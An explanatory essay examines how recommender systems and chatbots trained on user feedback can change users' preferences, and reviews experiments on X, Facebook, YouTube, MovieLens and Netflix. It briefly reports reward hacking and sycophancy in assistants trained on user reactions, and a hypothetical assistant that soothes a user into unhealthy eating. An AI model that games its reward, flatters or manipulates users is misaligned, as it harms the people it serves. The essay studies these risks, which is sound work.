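# Whether preference changes caused by recommender systems should count as harms when AI is trained on user feedback

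## How systems that learn from users can change what users want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as films, posts, songs or products, to show a person. Most large ones learn from user feedback, which means signals such as clicks, watch time and thumbs-up ratings. Chatbots now learn from similar signals. In both cases, the resulting system may change the people who supply the feedback. Someone who uses a film service for a year may develop a different taste in films, and the service's engineers will then train the next version on feedback that reflects the new taste.

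A preference is a person's standing disposition to rank one option above another. An induced preference change is a change in someone's preferences that would not have happened, or not in that way, without the system. Developers cannot tell from user feedback alone whether such changes are harms, because the feedback comes from the people whose preferences may have changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that after a while nobody can tell whether a system is doing its job well or has changed its users so that the job is easy.

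### The feedback loop

Ines, a hypothetical viewer, watches many kinds of film, including comedies, documentaries, old westerns and the occasional thriller. Her film service continually repeats the same four steps.

1. The system shows her something. Tonight her front page leads with thrillers, because people with similar histories finished them.
2. She reacts. She starts one, watches it to the end and gives it a thumbs-up.
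3. The service scores the reaction. A finished film earns more than one she dropped after ten minutes.
4. The service updates the system on the scored reactions, and thrillers move further up her page.

The next time the page loads, Ines has seen more thrillers than she otherwise would have. If they have given her a taste for the genre, the system has partly caused her next reaction, but the score does not show this.

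The score is often a weighted sum. When Twitter, now X, published the core of its ranking method, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* explained the formula. Models predict the probability of each kind of reaction the user might have to a post. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products, and posts with higher totals go higher in the feed. The code that X released in January 2026 uses a newer kind of model, adapted from the Grok-1 language model, but according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), it still orders posts by predicted engagement, meaning how much people use and react to a service.

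### Preferences and their lookalikes

Suppose that after three months, thrillers make up nine-tenths of what Ines watches. Her preferences may have changed, but several other causes would produce the same viewing record. She may have learned that a director she had always dismissed makes films she enjoys, which is a new belief about what suits her existing taste. A hard winter at work may have put her in the mood for absorbing plots. She may play whatever is in the first row out of habit. Or the page may offer her thirty thrillers and two comedies, which is a change in her options rather than her preferences.

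We can tell these apart by asking what Ines would choose on an ordinary evening, when she is rested and has the whole catalogue in front of her, with a fair description of every film. If she would now pick the thriller, but three months earlier would have picked a comedy under the same conditions, her preferences have changed.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. They place preferences among states of mind about how the world ought to be, rather than those that describe it. But they also count everything that motivates behaviour as part of preference, including habits, emotional reactions and some beliefs, such as beliefs about what an action will lead to. This definition suits research into every way software can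 influence people. It is less useful for deciding what counts as harm, because Ines can escape a lopsided front page by switching to another service, but she would still have any new taste she had acquired.

The categories overlap. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preference cause each other, so people often do something first and come to like it later. Ashton and Franklin point to a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered participants' answers about their own views, and many participants then shifted their views to match the altered answers. Similarly, a habit that began because of a page's layout could become a preference. Watch logs are poor evidence of whether a user's preferences have changed or only their behaviour. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer from behaviour both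 what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it, unless the observer makes assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like.

### How recommenders and assistants learn

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a film ranker that Netflix engineers built on a large language model and tested on about 10% of Netflix traffic for four weeks. Each training example is laid out like a short conversation, with a member's history and circumstances (device, time of day, country) on one side and what the member did next on the other, such as playing a title, abandoning it or giving it a thumbs-up. Training treats titles that drew long plays or strong explicit feedback as the right answers and raises the model's scores for them.

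The engineers refresh this part of the system often to keep up with new releases and members' latest interests. On an offline measure of ranking quality, the refresh improved on the underlying model by 35–50% when that model was new and by roughly 80% two weeks later. The engineers write that the gain grew partly because members' interests had evolved. The training data don't record why interests evolve, so if the service itself moved Ines towards thrillers, the next refresh uses her new viewing simply as evidence of her interests.

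Li and colleagues warn of a related danger, that training on raw interactions could favour binge-watching over discovery. They therefore weight each training example using separate models, which estimate how well a piece of engagement predicts longer-term results, such as members coming back and exploring more of the catalogue. This should help Ines keep some variety, but it doesn't solve the basic problem, because a viewer whose taste the service has changed may come back too.

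Assistants such as ChatGPT learn by a different route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the method into two parts. People first compare pairs of answers to the same question, and engineers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

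P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. In the other part of the method, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores now replace people's judgments, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as the optimization target for this stage.

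Many RLHF projects keep raters separate from users. Annotators work from written guidelines, so an answer that flatters Ines has little effect on their ratings. Training on feedback from live users removes that separation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a team at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a "Love" reaction, and used it alongside goals for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose 28% in live tests, but the team also ran into reward hacking, where a model raises its score without the quality the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for a ChatGPT update (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). So if Ines asks an assistant what to watch, and gives a thumbs-up when it suggests a thriller and compliments her eye for suspense, she is in much the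 same loop as before.

### Side effects and incentives

Any recommender will influence its users somehow. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, cite earlier studies in which changes to what people saw online affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. For training, it matters whether influencing users raises the system's score.

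Suppose the service picks each film based only on how likely Ines is to finish it. She is slightly more likely to finish thrillers, so it shows her mostly thrillers, and some months later her taste has narrowed. The narrowing was a side effect, since the system got no reward for it when choosing each film.

Now suppose the score is the number of films a user finishes over six months. The number of future steps a score covers is its horizon, and lengthening it can change which choice scores best. In an invented example, Ines starts ten films a month. When the system shows her a mixed selection, she finishes five a month, for a total of 30. When it shows her only thrillers, she is bored and finishes four in the first month, but then she acquires the taste and finishes eight a month, for a total of 4 + 5 × 8 = 44. A system that maximises the one-month total will keep her selection mixed. A system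 that maximises the six-month total will show her thrillers even while they bore her, because the change in her taste produces the extra fourteen films. An objective of this kind contains an influence incentive, which means that every best-scoring policy, or rule for choosing what to show, changes the person who does the scoring. Nobody has to intend this, and the system needs no concept of taste. It only has to learn from the data that certain sequences of films lead to higher totals.

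Some commercial recommender systems already optimize for long-term outcomes. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of each ranking. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system deployed at Pinterest that aims at long-term engagement and retention. One of that system's rewards is for uses of the service beyond a person's established interests. This works against narrowing and shows that a system can also earn reward by broadening people's interests.

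The best-known argument about such incentives comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell wrote that social media companies typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximise clicks. He argued that an algorithm does this better by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by just showing them what they like to click on, because it is easier to supply predictable users with items they will click. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, and he blamed the process for, among other things, a resurgence of fascism.

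A user's choices can become easier to predict without the user enjoying them more. If Ines wants a comedy on half her evenings and a thriller on the other half, and the service cannot tell which evening is which, it will guess wrong half the time. Once she wants a thriller every night, it will rarely guess wrong, even if she enjoys her evenings no more than before.

Russell's argument correctly describes what a long-horizon objective rewards, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, questioned whether it described what social media had already done by 2019. The post accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but suggested that in existing systems, noise and the much larger gains from matching people's present tastes would probably swamp any gain from changing them. It also objected that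 introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes their next clicks easier to predict without changing what they want. This second objection is sound, and it rests on the distinction between preferences and options made earlier. The first is somewhat weaker now that YouTube ranks videos by estimated long-term value, but Wang and colleagues' system builds its reward from what users do within single sessions, and a taste may take months to form.

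### What counting a change as a harm could mean

On a common definition, harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Applying this to Ines requires knowing how her preferences would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe. It also requires a standard for judging whether she is worse off. People usually judge that by what the person prefers, but Ines's preferences have changed. Last autumn she would have been sorry to hear that she would stop watching documentaries, and now she doesn't miss them. Always judging by her earlier preferences would count every welcome discovery as a loss, while always judging by her later ones would excuse any change thorough enough to leave her content.

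Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a higher-stakes case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than steady encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The assistant has served her according to her final preferences but manipulated her according to her initial ones. Philosophers discussed this puzzle long before recommender systems existed, notably through Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who expects to lose his ideals. Some effects are easier to judge. If Alice falls ill, or the thrillers keep Ines up until two in the morning, the earlier and later person can probably agree that something went wrong.

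A developer who had settled these questions would still have to decide how to use the answers in training. One option is to add a penalty for unwanted preference change to the objective. If E is engagement and D is the measured amount of unwanted change, the system maximises E − λD, where λ is a weight set by the developer. For any finite λ, a large enough gain in engagement will outweigh the penalty for some unwanted change. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose a penalty of this general kind.

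A constraint rules out such trade-offs. The system maximises E while keeping D below a fixed limit, however much engagement it could gain by exceeding that limit. Companies already set such limits on other quantities. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues use AI agents to choose which changes to the recommender go to live trials, and the agents' instructions include a rule that a certain metric must not rise by more than 1%.

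The developer can instead leave the objective alone, train the system as usual, and test it before release. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, when it shipped the update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when results from user trials are good. Such a test can draw on the judgement of human testers, which is hard to write into a formula, and the system has less opportunity to exploit the test's flaws because the test isn't part of training. But a test catches the problem only after training has produced it, and if the objective rewards changing people, the next candidate is likely to have the same fault. Penalties, constraints and tests all require a way to measure how far a system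 has moved people's preferences, and engagement figures don't measure this. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2022 that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well if the user stayed engaged.

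## X's feed and political opinions: an experiment on nearly 5,000 users

Nobody can observe what a person would have thought without a feed, but researchers can estimate a feed's average effect on a group by randomly assigning people to different feeds. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the feed. Outsiders can seldom run such experiments because companies control their feeds.

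In 2023, however, X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used X's ranking algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts the user did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's help, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

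### Switching the algorithm on and off

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After they answered a survey in July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, with equal odds, and paid them to stay on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. The second survey was completed by 4,965 people. About 22% of those who finished the first survey dropped out, at almost the same rate for both feeds.

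Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random regardless of previous use, which gave them two experiments. They could measure the effect of switching to the algorithm among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of leaving it among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed, in each case by comparison with people who kept the feed they had.

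Most participants kept to the feed they were assigned. In the second survey, 85% said they had used it always or most of the time. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded their actual setting, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. The main results compare everyone by assigned feed, including people who didn't keep to it, which if anything makes the effects look smaller.

The extension also saved the first 100 posts that each person would see under each setting, so the researchers could compare the two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had more posts from entertainment accounts (52% against 42%) and political activists (27% against 21.5%), but fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). Its share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher, and its share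 of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher.

### Effects on opinions

People who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative opinions than people who stayed on the chronological feed. The table gives the differences, with the 95% confidence interval for switching the algorithm on. None of the differences for switching it off was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | 95% interval | Algorithm switched off |
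|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 points |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 points |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 points | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 points |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 points |
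| Combined index of political attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02 standard deviations |

The priorities in the first row are issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Several of the intervals come close to zero, so any one of these rows would be weak evidence on its own. The combined index is more convincing because it pools every question about policy and current political news, which avoids the risk of picking out a chance result. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small: if attitudes follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. But on a service with tens of millions of users, an effect of that size could change many people's minds.

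Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The estimated effect on the two combined was almost exactly zero. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, wrote in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm seems to have shifted specific positions within people's existing ideological frameworks, without converting anyone to another party.

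The breakdown by party fits her reading. Republicans and independents account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample is too small to be sure of this. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, a larger rise than for other users, so more exposure evidently did little to change the views of people who were not already open to the message.

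### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Switching the algorithm on made users more conservative, but switching it off did not make users less conservative. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called this asymmetry their most striking finding in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). A small sample cannot explain it, since three times as many people took part in the switch-off comparison as in the switch-on comparison. The reported figures for the combined index imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off, which rules out a reversal of 0.12.

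Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is largely the accounts people follow. Suppose Ines, the film viewer from the earlier example, tries the algorithmic feed for the summer. It shows her posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she likes them and follows the account. When she goes back to the chronological feed in September, she still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows every account she follows.

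The data support each step of this story. Participants who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.32), but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. The extension also showed that if they returned to a chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of posts would be 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout, a relative increase of 60%. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

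So part of the lasting effect may come from the accounts people now follow rather than from a lasting change in their opinions. If Ines cleared out her list of accounts, her new opinions might fade, or they might persist. The experiment doesn't show which. The difference matters for deciding what to do, because a company could let users undo every follow the algorithm prompted, but it couldn't undo a change in their opinions the same way.

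The asymmetry could also arise if people who avoid the algorithm react to it unusually strongly and it never had much effect on anyone else. No participant went through both switches, so the asymmetry is between two different groups of people. Those who started with the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more for news. The researchers reweighted the data to even out these differences and the results held, but they acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control.

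The raw averages give some reason to doubt this. After seven weeks, 40.9% of the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Among long-standing users of the algorithmic feed who kept it, the figure was 41.0%. Those who switched were also close to the long-standing users on policy priorities and on the Trump investigations. These similarities would fit an algorithm that changes people's opinions when they start using it, with the effect then lasting. But the groups were different to begin with, so the match could be a coincidence.

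### Experiments that found little or no effect

This study's findings differ from the best-known earlier evidence. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge, polarization on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

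The researchers had only tested switching the algorithm off, so their result doesn't show that feed algorithms have little political effect, though many people took it that way. On X, too, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, even though switching it on did. Facebook users in 2020 had used ranked feeds for years. If those feeds had influenced their opinions, or their choice of pages and groups, three months of chronological order would not necessarily have reversed it.

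Experiments in which people quit a platform fit this explanation, because quitting cuts them off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, from the 2020 election, quitting reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold set in advance.

This doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm changed opinions. Facebook differs from X in both service and content, and a null result after switching off an algorithm could mean either that its effect lasted or that it had none. A switch-off experiment measures how quickly an algorithm's influence wears off, but provides little evidence of how large that influence was.

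Experiments on individual users also miss effects that reach everyone at once. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. A user with a chronological feed still reads posts written for the algorithm. If both groups in an experiment read those posts, comparing the groups will not reveal the effect. This limitation applies equally to the X and Meta studies.

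The YouTube evidence has a different limitation, which is that it covers only short-term exposure. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos. A "slanted" version offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the other side, while a "balanced" version offered two of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

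Liberals given the slanted version chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often, but the slant barely changed people's opinions. The researchers could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on an attitude scale from 0 to 1, and they found none in most comparisons. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some people a series of increasingly extreme videos and again found no substantial effect.

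This is good evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. We can't infer much from it about seven weeks of daily use, and Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects of long exposure. The two versions of their site also differed by only one recommendation in four. The videos themselves could persuade people. Starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video affected moderates' views, and the effect was two or three times the smallest shift that the researchers could reliably detect for the recommendations. A modest change in the mix of later recommendations did not add much to that effect.

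### Re-ranking hostile posts

Each of these experiments changed a whole feed or set of recommendations, so useful and harmful changes could have cancelled out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of certain political posts. In their experiment, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that rearranged the "For you" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and the extension could move any post that had at least four.

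The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three served as a baseline. For the remaining week, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. A parallel experiment added hostile posts to other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts warmed by 2.11 degrees (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more cooled by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimate that American society takes about three years to change by as much.

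The emotional effects were shorter-lived. People felt less angry and less sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion. Nobody knows how long the extra warmth lasted. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the size of the effects, since the participants had very political feeds and the election campaign was at its most heated.

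The experiment also had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and reposted content. Piccardi and colleagues see this as good news, because a company could reduce hostility at little cost to its business. But it also means that an engineer who looked only at engagement could have shipped either version without noticing that one made people like their political opponents less.

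Piccardi and colleagues found that a few hostile posts can change people's feelings about the other party, but Gauthier and colleagues found no such change from X's entire algorithm, even though it seems to favour such posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with chronological order and found that the engagement-based ranking amplified hostility towards the other side and made readers feel worse about their opponents. But that study measured reactions to particular tweets. Over seven weeks, the algorithm also replaces a great deal of news with entertainment, and a chronological feed full of partisan accounts can itself be hostile. Piccardi and colleagues held nearly everything else constant, so there were fewer other differences between feeds to offset the effect of the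 hostile posts.

### Opinions, priorities, information or values

If the algorithm changed the preferences of X's users, rather than their beliefs, they would rank things differently even with the same information. The closest measure of this is the question about policy priorities, in which people put issues in order. But someone may move crime up the list because they now care more about safety, or because they have read fifty posts that say crime is rising. The algorithm did change people's information, since it showed them fewer than half as many posts from news organisations and more from activists.

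The other questions are even harder to classify as beliefs or preferences. Participants could object to the Trump investigations as contrary to the rule of law or as an attempt to stop his campaign, and both objections are partly claims about what prosecutors were doing. A person's view of Zelensky likewise depends on what they have heard about the war. To separate belief from preference, researchers could give both groups the same fair briefing at the end and then ask again. If the gap closed, the feed had mostly changed what people believed. Gauthier and colleagues did not do this. They also surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, so it is unclear whether the new opinions would have lasted through a month away from X.

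The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities are harder to change than opinions on current issues, and that several weeks may be too short to shift them. That is plausible, but for now it is a guess about what a longer experiment would find.

The experiment provides no evidence that anyone's basic values changed. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users how much they cared about things like tradition, security and caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts leaned slightly the other way (−0.15). The researchers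 did not test whether months of such posts would change people's values.

### Influence, harm and what the training rewarded

The X experiment shows that a feed in real use influenced its users, but not that it left them worse off. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and happiness and found no significant effect from either switch. These are blunt measures, and if a change in political opinion does harm, the harm may fall mostly on other people, through elections and policy.

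The direction of the change also doesn't settle whether it was harmful. Many conservatives would say that the users now saw things more clearly. Anyone who counts the shift as a harm because it went to the right should ask whether an equal shift to the left, produced by the same means, would also be a harm. If it would, their objection must be to the means. They could object, for example, that activists replaced reporters in the feed without readers asking for it.

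It is also unclear whether the training encouraged the shift or the shift was a side effect, like the narrowing of Ines's taste under a system that looks only one film ahead. The ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023 promotes posts that people are likely to react to now, and doesn't reward changing what they will react to next month. Epstein and colleagues note that it gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to posts they dislike, so this weighting could explain why the algorithm promotes values that users don't share, even if nothing rewards it for changing users' values.

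Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, made a similar point to Science Media Centre Spain. On this view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the change in opinions was a by-product of ranking for attention. Elon Musk's politics may not explain the change, since Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before he bought the company. They do say, however, that the effects depend on a platform's owner.

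Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but that could easily be because it showed people posts that were more popular. To show that the system has an incentive to influence opinions, researchers would have to find that people engaged more because their opinions had changed, and that the system's score covered a long enough period to include the extra engagement.

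## Film and video recommendations: when choices change but tastes may not

Political opinions mix preferences with beliefs about the world, so it is hard to tell which of the two a feed has changed. Changes in film preferences ought to be easier to identify, because whether someone enjoys thrillers depends much less on what they have read in the news. Streaming services also record almost everything their customers watch, but those records show choices rather than tastes.

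Ines could start watching more thrillers without any change in her tastes. She may have formed a habit or learned something new about particular films. Thrillers may also be more prominent on her page, so she notices them first (salience). Or the system may have learned more about her. She may always have liked slow, tense films, and the service may now be recommending ones that suit her better.

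Programmers can make simulated users' tastes change, but researchers studying real viewers have to infer a change in taste by ruling out other explanations for changes in what they choose. Most experiments on film and video were designed to answer different questions.

### Ratings that follow predictions

Many recommenders display a predicted rating beside each item. In a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether these predictions influence the ratings people then give. A journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, followed in 2013.

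In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Most of them also saw what they took to be the system's prediction of their rating. The researchers had made this number up, and it was either 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 on average, those who saw the low one gave it 2.78, and those who saw no number gave it 3.22. The gap between the high and low groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for such a small intervention.

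In a second experiment, about a quarter of the 197 participants saw no prediction. The rest saw one from a working recommender, which the researchers left unchanged for some and raised or lowered by 1.5 points for others. Ratings in the raised and lowered groups differed by about half a standard deviation. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers changed the predictions by several different amounts. For every point they added or subtracted, people's own ratings moved by 0.35 points on average.

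Adomavicius and colleagues took this as strong evidence that preferences are malleable, but one of their results suggests a more modest reading. In the sitcom experiment, it made no difference whether people saw the number before or after the episode. Those who saw it afterwards gave average ratings of 3.43 and 2.88, and by then the number could no longer affect how much they had enjoyed watching. The researchers concluded that the effect probably arises while people are deciding on a rating. This is anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgment close to a number one has just seen. If Ines thinks a film was worth three stars, or maybe three and a half, seeing a 4.5 on the screen could lead her to choose three and a half.

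The effect isn't only anchoring on a number, though. It almost vanished when the researchers described the system as an early version still under test, so people seem to give the prediction some weight as evidence. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by the same team, found that graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but no display removed the bias completely. The abstract of a talk on this research, ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, reports that displayed recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. That result is harder to explain as people using the star scale loosely, but a price is also a number that people have to come up with on the spot.

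None of the three experiments tested for a lasting change of taste, for example by checking whether people who saw a high number later chose to watch more of the show. The results still matter for training because the distorted ratings become training data. Suppose Ines would have given a film three stars, but the system predicts four. If seeing that prediction raises her rating by 0.35, to 3.35, the system's measured error falls from 1 to 0.65, which makes it look about a third more accurate than it is. The next version will then be trained on a rating that the current version partly caused.

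### What a recommendation adds to being seen

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of salience from that of information. They ran a six-month experiment in 2021 with 1,006 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with similar predicted ratings. They randomly assigned one film from each set to a control group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a recommendation group.

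Films in the exposure-only group could appear in a survey, where users saw the title and poster and stated how they expected to rate the film and how sure they were. Films in the recommendation group could appear in the same survey and among the eight "top picks" on the home page, with a predicted rating. Control films appeared in neither place.

Recommending a film increased viewing more than only showing its poster. On the stricter of two measures of viewing, people watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommended films. On the looser measure, based on ratings alone, the figures were 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. Both sets of figures cover the films that the experiment actually showed to users and the other films in the same groups of three.

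Aridor and colleagues attribute the difference largely to information. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about, and recommendations changed both expectations and certainty among people who had been very unsure. But even for the most uncertain people, the estimates imply that a recommendation brought their expected rating only about 0.05 stars closer to the prediction. Elsewhere in the data, an expected rating one full star higher goes with about one percentage point more viewing. On these figures, changes in belief can explain very little of the extra 1.8 points.

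The researchers reasonably reply that they could only ask again about films people had not yet watched, so anyone whom a recommendation fully persuaded dropped out of the comparison. Still, a place in the top row gives a film more exposure than a survey question does, and it puts the trailer one click away. Recommendations raised visits to a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, while the survey had no such effect. Some of the effect that seems to come from information may therefore come from making the film easier to notice.

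In *The Value of Recommender Systems*, the plan they registered for the experiment, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) noted that anchoring might move expected ratings towards the prediction, as it does with ratings of familiar films. They therefore planned to check whether people also became more certain, which would suggest that they had learned something. On average, people did not become more certain.

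The experiment couldn't have detected a change in taste, because its model assumes that how much a person would enjoy each film is fixed, though they don't yet know it. But the results suggest how people could come to watch more and more of one kind of film without their tastes changing. After watching a film, people became more certain about similar films, and greater certainty is associated with more viewing. One good thriller could lead Ines to watch several more simply because she now has a better idea of what to expect.

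### Netflix: better predictions and more viewing

Research at Netflix has used far larger samples. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) fitted a statistical model of daily choices to the records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles. According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%. Replacing it with a list of the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%, and returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%.

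Netflix did not make these replacements. The researchers ran a randomised experiment that made some categories of title more or less prominent for different users, and used it to check the model. The experiment showed how viewing moved from one title to another, and the model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.86. This is good support for the model's account of which titles substitute for each other, but weaker support for its estimate of what would happen if the whole recommender were replaced.

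The model also estimates why the typical user who is recommended a title on Netflix is more likely to watch it than the average user who isn't. About 51% of the gap is because the system picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% is because those people also respond more strongly than others to seeing it recommended. Only 7% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody. So Ines may watch the thrillers on her page mainly because the system is good at finding the people most likely to watch them.

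The model works out each user's preferences from their viewing history. It describes their taste at one moment but not how they came by it, so if a year of recommendations gave Ines her liking for thrillers, the model treats it as her own preference. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating the effects of past choices from lasting differences between people. They also decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users.

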